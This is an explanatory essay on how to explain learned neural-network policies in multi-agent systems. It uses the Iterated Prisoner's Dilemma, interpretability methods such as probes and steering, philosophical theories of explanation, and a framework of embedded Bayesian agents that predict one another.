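# Explaining Neural-Network Policies in Multi-Agent Systems: High-Level Accounts and Step-by-Step Traces

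## What is a neural policy in a multi-agent system, and why can it not simply be read?

A multi-agent system is an environment in which several agents act and affect one another's results, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction, or two programs in a repeated game. In many such systems, the agents learn their behaviour instead of having it written by hand. The learned behaviour is stored in a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are set by training. Researchers often describe the trained agent in strategic terms, for instance by saying that it infers its partner's strategy and plays the best reply. Such a description is easy to give, but the network holds only the constants, and how the description relates to them is much less obvious.

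### Agents, policies and parameters

Such agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe it as a loop. The agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number used to grade the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy. The aim is a high total reward over an episode (one complete run of the task), usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

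The policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. For a small task the rule can be a table with a row for every situation. Larger tasks have too many situations for that, so designers use a mathematical function with adjustable constants, the parameters, and most of the time the function is a neural network. The result is a neural policy, a rule that exists only as learned numbers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, write it as

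$$\pi^i(a^i_t \mid x^i_{\le t};\ \phi^i)$$

This is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ at time $t$, given its parameters $\phi$ and the history $x$ of everything it has observed, done and received up to that point.

Training changes only the parameters $\phi$. The common method estimates the gradient, which is the direction of change in $\phi$ that raises expected total reward fastest, then takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times. Reward is the only criterion, so training does not favour parameters that are easier to read. After training, $\phi$ stays fixed but the history keeps growing, so the agent can still change its behaviour during an episode. Researchers call this in-context learning.

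### What the other agents add

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners share one environment. The field's textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), lists four difficulties that come with this: non-stationarity, equilibrium selection, credit assignment, and scaling to many agents. The first three matter even with two agents.

An agent cannot see the other agents' observations, rewards or policies, and when everyone moves at once, it must choose without knowing their choices. This is why the formula includes the history. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that even an agent with a full view of the environment needs the history, because it cannot see the others' policies directly and must estimate them from their past actions.

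When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes over time even if the rules of the game stay the same. This is a form of non-stationarity. Maisonhaute and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors as an example. If A always plays Rock, B does best with Paper. Once training has moved A to Paper, B should play Scissors, although the state B observes looks the same as before. This makes B harder to explain, because its parameters result from adjustments to many earlier versions of A, most of which no longer exist. "B plays the best reply" is an incomplete explanation unless we specify the opponent's policy.

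Credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action led to a reward, makes a policy's parameters even harder to interpret. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a reward of 1 for each item that either collects. If A walks away from an item just as B picks up another, both agents receive the reward, and training may strengthen A's mistake. Because a parameter's value can result from this kind of coincidence, we can't assume that every parameter has its value for a good reason.

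### The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

The remaining difficulty is that several equilibria are possible. This is easiest to see in a particular game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes the payoffs below (one's own first) as the most common in the literature.

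| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each scores 1, when both could have scored 3 by cooperating. The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is this game played repeatedly by the same pair. Some studies use different numbers with the same ranking. Weis and colleagues, for example, use 1, 0, 2 and −1 in place of 3, 1, 5 and 0.

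A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, $\pi^*$ the joint policy and $\pi^{-i*}$ the part of it that belongs to the others, the condition is

$$J^i(\pi^*) \ \ge\ J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i*})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma only mutual defection passes this test.

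Repetition changes that. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability $\delta$, and that one player uses tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. The other player can cooperate throughout and earn 3 every round, or defect once and then return to cooperating, which earns 5 now and 0 in the next round instead of 3 and 3. Defecting once is better only if 5 exceeds $3 + 3\delta$, that is, if $\delta$ is below two thirds, and defecting forever is better only if $\delta$ is below one half. So two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since either one would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating alone. There are many other equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) cites a "folk theorem" by which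 any fraction of mutual cooperation, from none to all, occurs in some equilibrium.

Learners in the same game can reach different outcomes. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who start with random strategies and accept a small change only when it raises their own payoff. Of 100,000 runs, about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation and most of the rest in mutual defection. Someone who knows the game, and knows that both players pursue reward, therefore still has to examine the policy to find out what training produced.

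### A policy that fits on one line

A reader can understand tit-for-tat just by looking at its parameters. It is a memory-one policy, meaning it considers only the last round, and any such policy consists of five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four joint outcomes. McAvoy and colleagues list these outcomes in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection, and the player's own last move comes first. In this notation, tit-for-tat is 1; 1, 0, 1, 0.

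Suppose tit-for-tat plays three rounds against an opponent that defects once and then cooperates. In round one the opening number is 1, so tit-for-tat cooperates. The opponent defects, the outcome is CD, and tit-for-tat earns 0 while the opponent earns 5. In round two the entry for CD is 0, so tit-for-tat defects. The opponent cooperates, the outcome is DC, and tit-for-tat earns 5 while the opponent earns 0. In round three the entry for DC is 1, so tit-for-tat cooperates again and both earn 3. We can name the number that produced each move. We can also tell that if the opponent had cooperated in round one, the entry for CC would have applied and tit-for-tat would have cooperated in round two.

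Even these five numbers are readable only because somebody fixed what each position means. A reader who thought the opponent's move came first would mistake them for a policy that repeats its own last move and so, because it starts by cooperating, always cooperates.

Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous in the 1980s, thought that this clarity was part of its strength. Later results weaken this idea. Researchers have since trained strategies, including small neural networks, against a large library of known ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one of the trained networks would have done better than tit-for-tat in either of Axelrod's tournaments. The encyclopedia calls these strategies "rather opaque" because it is not easy to calculate how one of them would act at a given moment. A computer can do that calculation easily, but it is hard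 to explain why it gives the result it does.

### A policy that does not

The learning agents of Weis and colleagues choose their moves with a neural network instead of a fixed rule like tit-for-tat. In each round, the network turns the latest observation, action and reward into lists of numbers, combines these with 128 numbers carried over from the previous round, which are its only memory of the game, and produces a probability for each move. The network is tiny, with some tens of thousands of parameters by the standard calculation for this type of network. The network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), trained on a one-player box-pushing puzzle, has about 1.29 million parameters, which is still small compared with a language model.

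Every step of such a network's computation can be inspected, but a complete record of the steps would not include reasons for the action. A program can print every multiplication and addition from the observation to the action, and a patient person could check them by hand. A typical line would read "0.37 times −0.82, add to the sum". The lines would be correct and together would fully determine the action, but the record would not include what 0.37 stands for or why the sum matters.

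People who call neural policies black boxes conflate several complaints. Sometimes the only obstacle is access. A company may keep its parameters secret, and in a game each player normally sees only the other's moves. Publishing the network removes this obstacle, and Taufeeque and colleagues published theirs.

Size alone would not make a policy opaque, though it makes one slow to read. Reading the Sokoban network's 1.29 million parameters at one per second would take fifteen days. A table like tit-for-tat's that covered the last ten rounds instead of the last one would contain slightly more numbers than that. It would need $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries, plus another 349,525 for the opening rounds, when fewer than ten have been played. Nobody would read the whole table, and one would still want a summary of the strategy. But each entry can be looked up by its history and gives the chance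 of cooperating after exactly that history, so the trace of any single move is one line long.

The network has no such addresses. Nearly all its parameters take part in every action, and none has an assigned function. Lin and colleagues describe a network's parameters as a "high-dimensional, unstructured, and non-unique representation of behavior". They are non-unique because different parameter files can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two of the 128 memory units in the small game-playing network, together with all their connections, changes the file but not the behaviour. The 128 units can be ordered in more than $10^{215}$ ways, all with the same behaviour, so a unit's position in the file carries no information about what it does. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents that need to understand one another should have policies written as source code, and they use a language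 model to write them.

Not everyone accepts their conclusion, because an unlabelled network may still be organised. Training may have produced units, or patterns across units, that perform recognisable functions, but researchers would have to discover these functions because nobody assigned them.

### Probes, ablation and steering

The search mostly concerns activations, the values that the network's units take while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether the opponent defected two rounds ago. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version to study what a network's middle layers contribute. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but, as Taufeeque and colleagues note,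 it does not show that the network uses it.

Ablation means removing something to see what changes. The thing removed may be part of the network, such as a group of units set to zero, or a condition of its training. For example, Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate when the training pool included five-number opponents, but ended in mutual defection when trained without them. Such a result shows that the missing thing mattered, but not what it did.

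Steering means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that it could make agents in a group more cooperative. Steering can also help test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, which the probe alone cannot show. If adding the direction that a probe links to "the opponent will defect" makes the agent defect too, that is some evidence that the network uses this information, though steering too strongly can simply produce random moves.

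### The question

A high-level account describes a policy in terms of goals, beliefs, strategies or an algorithm, without reference to the network's parts. A step-by-step trace follows a particular input through identified parts, each with a known role, to a particular action. Tit-for-tat has both, and a reader can check one against the other in a minute. A neural policy usually has a high-level account, often a persuasive one, but no trace. Whether such an account explains the behaviour or only summarises it depends on what would have to be true inside the network for "it infers its partner's strategy and plays the best reply" to describe how the network produces an action, and on how much of that anyone has been able to check.

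## What makes an account of a policy an explanation?

Suppose a trained agent cooperates in round 40 of an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and an observer says, "It cooperates because it expects its partner to reciprocate." Whether this explains anything depends first on what the observer wanted to know. At least five things about such an agent may need explaining, and an account can explain one without explaining the others.

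### Five things to explain

The learning algorithm is the easiest to explain, because people wrote it. The training code specifies how rewards change the parameters, but that does not explain why training produced this policy and not another. McAvoy and colleagues' simulated players all used the same learning rule and still reached different outcomes, so the rule alone cannot explain any of them. An explanation also has to include whatever differed between the runs, such as the starting strategies or, for the agents of Weis and colleagues, the training opponents.

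None of this explains how the finished policy works in general, including how the network uses a partner's moves. Why the policy took one particular action is a narrower question. Someone who knows that a player follows tit-for-tat still cannot say why it defected in round 40 without knowing what its opponent did in round 39. The group's behaviour may also need explaining, even when every policy in it is clear. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on, although neither player's rule involves taking turns.

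The observer's remark could be about several of these. If it is about training, it might mean that cooperating with partners who reciprocate earned more reward, so training strengthened that behavior. That could be true even if the network contains nothing like an expectation. If it is about how the policy works, it implies that the network forms some estimate of its partner and uses it. If it is about round 40, it implies that the estimate was high at that moment and that the network would have acted differently had it been lower.

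### Transparency, levels and opacity

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

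One can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Programmers have added so many local patches to some climate models that the overall algorithm is hard to make out, even though the code is available.

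Creel also points out that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that learns and the one that is learned. For the agents of Weis and colleagues, we know the learning algorithm because the researchers chose it, but we don't know the learned one, even with a complete record of the network's arithmetic. Tracing a single case is also a poor guide to the whole because, as Creel notes, the only path that anyone can follow through a program might be the one that immediately produces an error message.

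The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in his work on vision, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies it to neural networks. Marr's computational level concerns the goal of a computation and why it suits the task. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure for getting from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical system that carries out the procedure. At the computational level, tit-for-tat is a way to make cooperation worthwhile for a partner without losing much to a defector. At the algorithmic level, it stores the last outcome and looks up a number. At the implementation level, it could be a few bytes in a computer or a person holding a card.

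For a neural policy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications and the hardware at the implementation level, where we know essentially everything. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, puts the network's architecture at the algorithmic level. Designers pick the architecture before training starts, so Yao's placement would make the algorithmic level look better known than it is. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the structure worth explaining is the one that emerges during training. Two agents with the same architecture can learn different algorithms. The observer's word "expects" leaves the level unclear, because it may describe what the behaviour achieves or a quantity that the network computes.

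The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for this problem. In the 2009 definition that Creel quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a policy can become clear without changing. Someone with a printout of every multiplication behind the move in round 40 has all the elements of the calculation. But Kästner and Crook take the relevant elements to be the robust patterns that sustain a system's behaviour and matter for a person's purposes, and these are not on the printout. Philosophers disagree about whether such patterns must lie inside the network and whether anyone needs to know them.

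### Prediction and intervention

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designers intended, as when we rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this last strategy reliably predicts. On this view, if the most predictive interpretation of an agent's play includes a belief that its partner will reciprocate, then the agent has that belief.

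Dennett supports this with a thought experiment adapted from Robert Nozick. Martian physicists can predict every movement of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors without mentioning beliefs. But countless other movements of the fingers and the voice would have placed the same order, and Martians who do not see this have missed something real. Similarly, the person with the printout can calculate the agent's move but cannot see which other activations would have led to the same one.

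Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more exact. Listing every dot in a black-and-white image of 900 dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form stripes, a shorter description is enough, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. The same data may contain more than one such pattern. Two people who see different patterns, with different error rates, may both make money betting on the next dot, and there may be no ground for saying only one is right. Similarly, "it expects reciprocation" and "it repeats whatever worked" could both be real patterns in one agent's play.

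This could make it too easy to attribute beliefs. Dennett considers a lectern that "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so talk of its beliefs adds no predictive power. The observer's remark also adds none if the agent cooperates whatever happens, because "it always cooperates" predicts its moves just as well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that we should speak of beliefs only where doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. For example, an expectation of reciprocity might account for an agent's opening move, its response to a betrayal and its play near the end of the game.

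John McCarthy objected in his notes on *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1990) that we usually want more than prediction. We may want to say, for instance, that no argument would convince someone that 2 + 2 = 5, which is a claim about situations that may never arise. James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation is built around such claims. In Yao's summary, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability, and it is better to cite causes that still have their effect when background conditions change.

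Once it is made precise, the observer's remark supports such claims. Suppose the agent believes with probability $p$ that its partner plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise that its partner always defects. Suppose also that it is choosing between these same two policies for itself. With the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0, and a probability of 0.75 that the game continues after each round, its expected totals are

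$$\text{tit-for-tat: } 12p + 3(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{always defect: } 8p + 4(1-p)$$

Tit-for-tat is better if $p$ is above one fifth. For any continuation probability $\delta$ above one half, the condition is

$$p > \frac{1-\delta}{3\delta-1}$$

When $\delta$ rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to one seventeenth. So if the agent can observe $\delta$, and $p$ is 0.1, it should defect when $\delta$ is 0.75 and cooperate when $\delta$ is 0.9. A player with a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat would make the same first move in both games. An experimenter can check which happens without examining the network's internals.

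But very different processes can pass the same check. One network might calculate $p$ and compare it with the threshold. Another might have learned separate habits for short and long games and contain nothing that corresponds to $p$. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett answers that selection can produce order in behaviour without any matching structure. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though no part of a wing represents those principles. Training is also a kind of selection, so a policy could come to act as though it expected reciprocation without storing that expectation anywhere.

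That answer supports the reality of the pattern, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at a move. Dennett does argue that we can learn something about a system's internals from predicting its behaviour successfully. A simple thermostat could just as well control the level of water in a tank, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. A system with many senses and many possible responses can fit far fewer settings, and its internal organisation has to reflect the setting it is in. An agent that can only cooperate or defect is closer to the thermostat, which limits what we can learn about its internals from its behaviour in one game.

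Woodward's theory is stricter than Dennett's here because it requires the expectation to be something that one could change. An experimenter who alters the partner's past moves alters many inputs at once. If the agent then stops cooperating, this supports the observer's remark only if the altered moves affected the action by changing the expectation, and not in some other way. Checking this may require examining the network's internals.

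### Parts and their organisation

A second group of philosophers holds that explaining a system's behaviour requires looking inside the system. They follow Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who gave an influential account of mechanisms in 2000. Rabiza (2024) describes this account and applies it to explainable AI (XAI) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. On this account, a mechanism consists of parts, called entities, and the activities through which they produce change. These are organised so that they lead from a starting condition to a result. Explaining the result means describing the entities, their activities and how they are organised.

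Researchers usually develop a mechanistic explanation by breaking the behaviour down into smaller tasks (decomposition) and finding which part performs each (localisation). They may then build a working model from what they have learned (recomposition). The description can stop at parts that researchers in the field accept without further explanation, such as multiplication. For the agent in round 40, a mechanistic explanation might identify units that register the partner's last move, others that update an estimate of how the partner responds, and connections through which a high estimate makes cooperation more likely.

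Kästner and Crook argue for this approach with an example from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why the model relied on it. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to text about it, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones with other labels.

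Their fullest example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects curves. Units that respond to simple edge-like patterns feed into units that respond to lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. One of them then used that description to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. This is strong evidence that the description is right, because a wrong one would have been unlikely to work. However, the example concerns the early layers of a vision model, not an agent that has to respond to another agent.

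Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the requirement in terms of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The calculation with $p$ above could be behaviourally faithful and still have nothing to do with how the network works. They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent something: the activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent it. Under these conditions, the agent expects reciprocation only if altering the right activations could make it treat a defector as a reciprocator.

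Studies can easily fall short of this standard. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies locate a part that affects the behaviour and call it a mechanism. They point to research on language models in which finding where a model stores a fact did not ensure that a change there would edit the fact.

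A network may also have no such parts. It could spread each function over so many units that no division into parts makes sense, or it could use concepts that people cannot grasp. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be single units, that scientists have often invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, and that a system can be more or less decomposable. Researchers can find out how far a given network can be decomposed only by trying to decompose it.

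Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede more, presenting the assumption that people can understand what matters in such networks as a conjecture, without arguing for it. They call it "explanatory optimism" and say the whole enterprise depends on it. If it were false of some policy, this second group would have to say that nobody can explain how the policy works, however well they can predict its behaviour. Dennett would say that a good enough pattern in that behaviour is already something real we can know about the policy.

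### Different explanations for different questions

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that networks contain mechanisms but deny that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without any one of these being the only real level, and each part of a mechanism may contain a smaller mechanism. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. They call this view explanatory pluralism. They also object to a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and mechanisms, since a well-designed behavioural experiment can rule out some algorithms. The comparison of short and long games above is an experiment of this kind.

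One argument for pluralism is that "Why did it cooperate?" is incomplete without a contrast. Yao, drawing on Craver, holds that the relevant causes are those that make a difference to the contrast someone has in mind. Something the agent's partner did may explain why the agent cooperated in round 40 after defecting in round 39. We would need a separate explanation, perhaps the pool of training opponents, for why this agent cooperates when an identical network with different training defects.

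Yao divides explanations of AI into four types by what they help people do. Some show a model's inner mechanisms, some make a single output understandable, some give stable generalisations about the model's behaviour, and some justify using the model in a particular social setting.

Creel gives an example of a useful explanation that does not match the system's own process. LIME explains a single decision of a classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For a medical diagnosis, it might list sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The classifier itself weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and produces no such list. But a doctor can use the list, and could not use a record of the classifier's actual steps.

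Usefulness alone seems too weak a test, though, because it is hard to see how any satisfying story could fail it. Yao separates whether an explanation is true to the causes from whether it produces understanding, and an account can do one without the other. Which mistakes matter then depends on the question. LIME's list may be a good answer to a doctor who asks which symptoms mattered, but it is a wrong answer to an engineer who asks how the network computes its diagnosis. Similarly, the observer's remark about round 40 may be good advice for someone about to play against the agent and a false description of the network.

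Pluralists and mechanists disagree less than they appear to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person asking, including how much precision that person needs. But they also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, which faithful accounts approximate. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition. Suppose two researchers divide the same agent differently, and each correctly predicts what happens when they alter the parts they identified. Williams and colleagues would say that both may be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to show that one is closer to the ideal, or that the two describe the same thing at different levels of detail.

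### Reliability without explanation

Someone who only has to decide whether to rely on an agent might not need any of this. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends computational reliabilism, an account of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Durán had earlier developed it for computer simulations, partly with Nico Formanek. Advocates of transparency require the person to see how the algorithm reached its output and to have reasons to think that this is how it did so. A reliabilist requires only that the output come from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time.

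For Durán, reliability requires more than a high test score. The evidence for it consists of three types of "reliability indicators", which concern the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social process by which a community comes to regard it as reliable. People must also have specified, coded and maintained the system in line with such indicators.

This view is most convincing where transparency would mislead. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that the classifier is unreliable, even though showing which facial measurements led it to call someone a criminal might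 seem to justify the verdict. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well while misdescribing how the planets move, and designers can raise a network's accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Finding what is wrong with the classifier requires examining the research behind it as well as its internal workings.

Durán's definition concerns outputs that can be true or false, and cooperating in round 40 is neither. We might adapt the definition so that we may rely on the agent if it comes from a system that reliably cooperates with partners who reciprocate and protects itself from those who do not. This version does not need the observer's remark, because a reliabilist can leave open whether the agent expects anything.

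CLIP is a difficult case for reliabilism too, because testing had not exposed its vulnerability to written labels. Kästner and Crook argue that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. Multi-agent systems make this worse, because a new partner can produce histories unlike any in the tests. An agent might perform flawlessly against tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, and still fail against a partner that cooperates for fifty rounds and then exploits it.

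A reliabilist can answer that good scientific practice would include a search for such partners, and that test scores were never the only indicator. This answer is fair when future partners resemble those experts know about, but less reassuring when they do not, which is when an operator would most want to know what the agent's cooperation depends on. Kästner and Crook themselves treat mechanistic research as a complement to testing, and accept that for some uses nobody needs to know how the whole system works.

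### One remark and three policies

The differences between these views are easiest to see when several agents behave alike. Imagine three networks that all cooperate with a reciprocating partner in every round, including round 40. The first network estimates how likely its partner is to reciprocate, based on the last ten rounds, and acts on that estimate. The second works like the ten-round table described earlier, with a separate stored response for each history, and it always makes the same moves as the first. The third cooperates whatever its partner does.

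The statement "It cooperates because it expects its partner to reciprocate" is false of the third network on almost any view, and a few games against a defector would show this. By Dennett's standard, the statement is as true of the second network as of the first, since it predicts both equally well. Woodward's theory separates them because an experimenter could change the first network's estimate without changing the history, whereas the second network has only a history and stored responses to change, and no expectation. Mechanists would accept the statement only for the first network, and only after someone had found the estimate and shown how it leads to the move.

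A pluralist would ask what the remark is for. A player deciding whether to risk a defection can rely on it for either of the first two networks. An engineer who wants to make the agent less trusting by adjusting one quantity can use it only for the first. A reliabilist would treat the first two alike if they had the same record and had been developed with equal care, and would reject the third once the test partners included defectors. The first two networks always make the same moves, so watching them play cannot distinguish them, however long the game.

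## What does a theoretical framework explain about a trained multi-agent learner?

Besides watching a trained agent play, researchers can work out what an ideally rational agent would compute in the same situation and check how closely the trained agent resembles it. Two overlapping teams, made up mostly of Google researchers, have tried this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents that predict one another. Weis and colleagues later trained small networks to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, partly with a method inspired by that theory. Because the theory came before the trained agents, this work is a good case for seeing how much a high-level account can explain.

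### An agent that predicts itself

Standard theories of reinforcement learning separate an agent's policy from the environment it is trying to predict. This separation causes problems when the environment contains other agents that are predicting the agent's behavior. To predict them, the agent has to account for their predictions of it, so it needs a model that includes itself.

Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace the environment with a "universe", which assigns probabilities to entire histories, including both the agent's own actions and its percepts (observations and rewards). One universe might contain a tit-for-tat player facing a constant defector, and another might contain two copies of the same player. They call an agent that reasons about universes an embedded Bayesian agent, and their full framework MUPI.

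The agent does not know which universe it is in. It starts with a weight $w(\lambda)$ for each universe $\lambda$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so universes that gave a high probability to what just happened gain weight. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, its prediction of the next percept $e$ is

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\, \lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

Unusually, $w(\lambda \mid h, a)$ depends on the agent's own action $a$, so the agent treats that action as evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about the other agents. If it suspects that its partner is a copy of itself, it predicts that the partner will cooperate when it considers cooperating and defect when it considers defecting, although its move cannot affect the partner's move in the same round. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one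 would most like to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round and do not know that they are identical. Each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to its partner being an exact copy of itself, and probability $1-\alpha$ to its partner's policy being an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then gives the agent 1 point more than defecting if its partner is a copy, and 1 point less if its partner is independent, whatever that partner does. So the agent should cooperate when $\alpha > 1/2$.

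Now suppose that both have defected in every round so far, and let $m$ be the probability that a policy from the pool would have done that. If the partner is a copy, only one policy had to behave this way. If it is independent, two did, which is less likely. The probability that the partner is a copy is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, this probability is 0.3 before the first round, so both agents defect. If $m$ is 0.5 after one round, the probability rises to 0.46 and they defect again. If $m$ is 0.4 after two rounds, it reaches 0.52, and they cooperate from then on. "It cooperates because it expects its partner to do the same" is literally true of this agent, because the expectation is a number in the calculation and we can identify the round in which it passed one half.

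### Mutual prediction without an endless regress

The agent can rely on its predictions only if the real universe is among those it considers and has a weight above zero. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. If it holds, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. They converge even if the other agents keep learning, because a universe can include their learning.

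The condition is hard to meet when several such agents interact. Suppose agent 1 works out its best reply to a set of policies that agent 2 might have. That reply may not be among the policies that agent 2 considers. Adding it to agent 2's set changes agent 2's beliefs, which may change its best reply. The new reply may be missing from agent 1's set, and adding it there can cause the same problem again.

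Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by looking for a fixed point, a set of universes that already contains agents reasoning with that same set. For example, suppose each of two players cooperates with probability 0.2 plus half the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. If each tried to simulate the other, including the other's simulation of it, neither would finish. But the equation $p = 0.2 + p/2$ has the solution 0.4, and if both players assume 0.4, both are right. The framework does something similar on a much larger scale, using an idealised predictor that all the agents can consult and whose answers already account for the agents' use of it.

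Meulemans and colleagues say that the ideal agents are incomputable and that any practical approximation "will likely violate the grain-of-truth property". Exact Bayesian updating is also generally intractable. The agents must all use the same predictor, so part of their agreement is built in. It is an open question how much of the benefit an approximate agent would keep.

The suggested practical counterpart to the ideal agent is a neural network such as a transformer, the type behind most language models, trained on data from agents that predict one another. Such a network always returns a prediction without getting caught in a regress, because it does not explicitly simulate agents predicting each other. The analogy makes it plausible that a network could predict without this simulation, but does not explain what it computes instead. The ideal agent learns by applying Bayes' rule to one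 unbroken history, whereas networks usually learn by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes.

### Beliefs that play never contradicts

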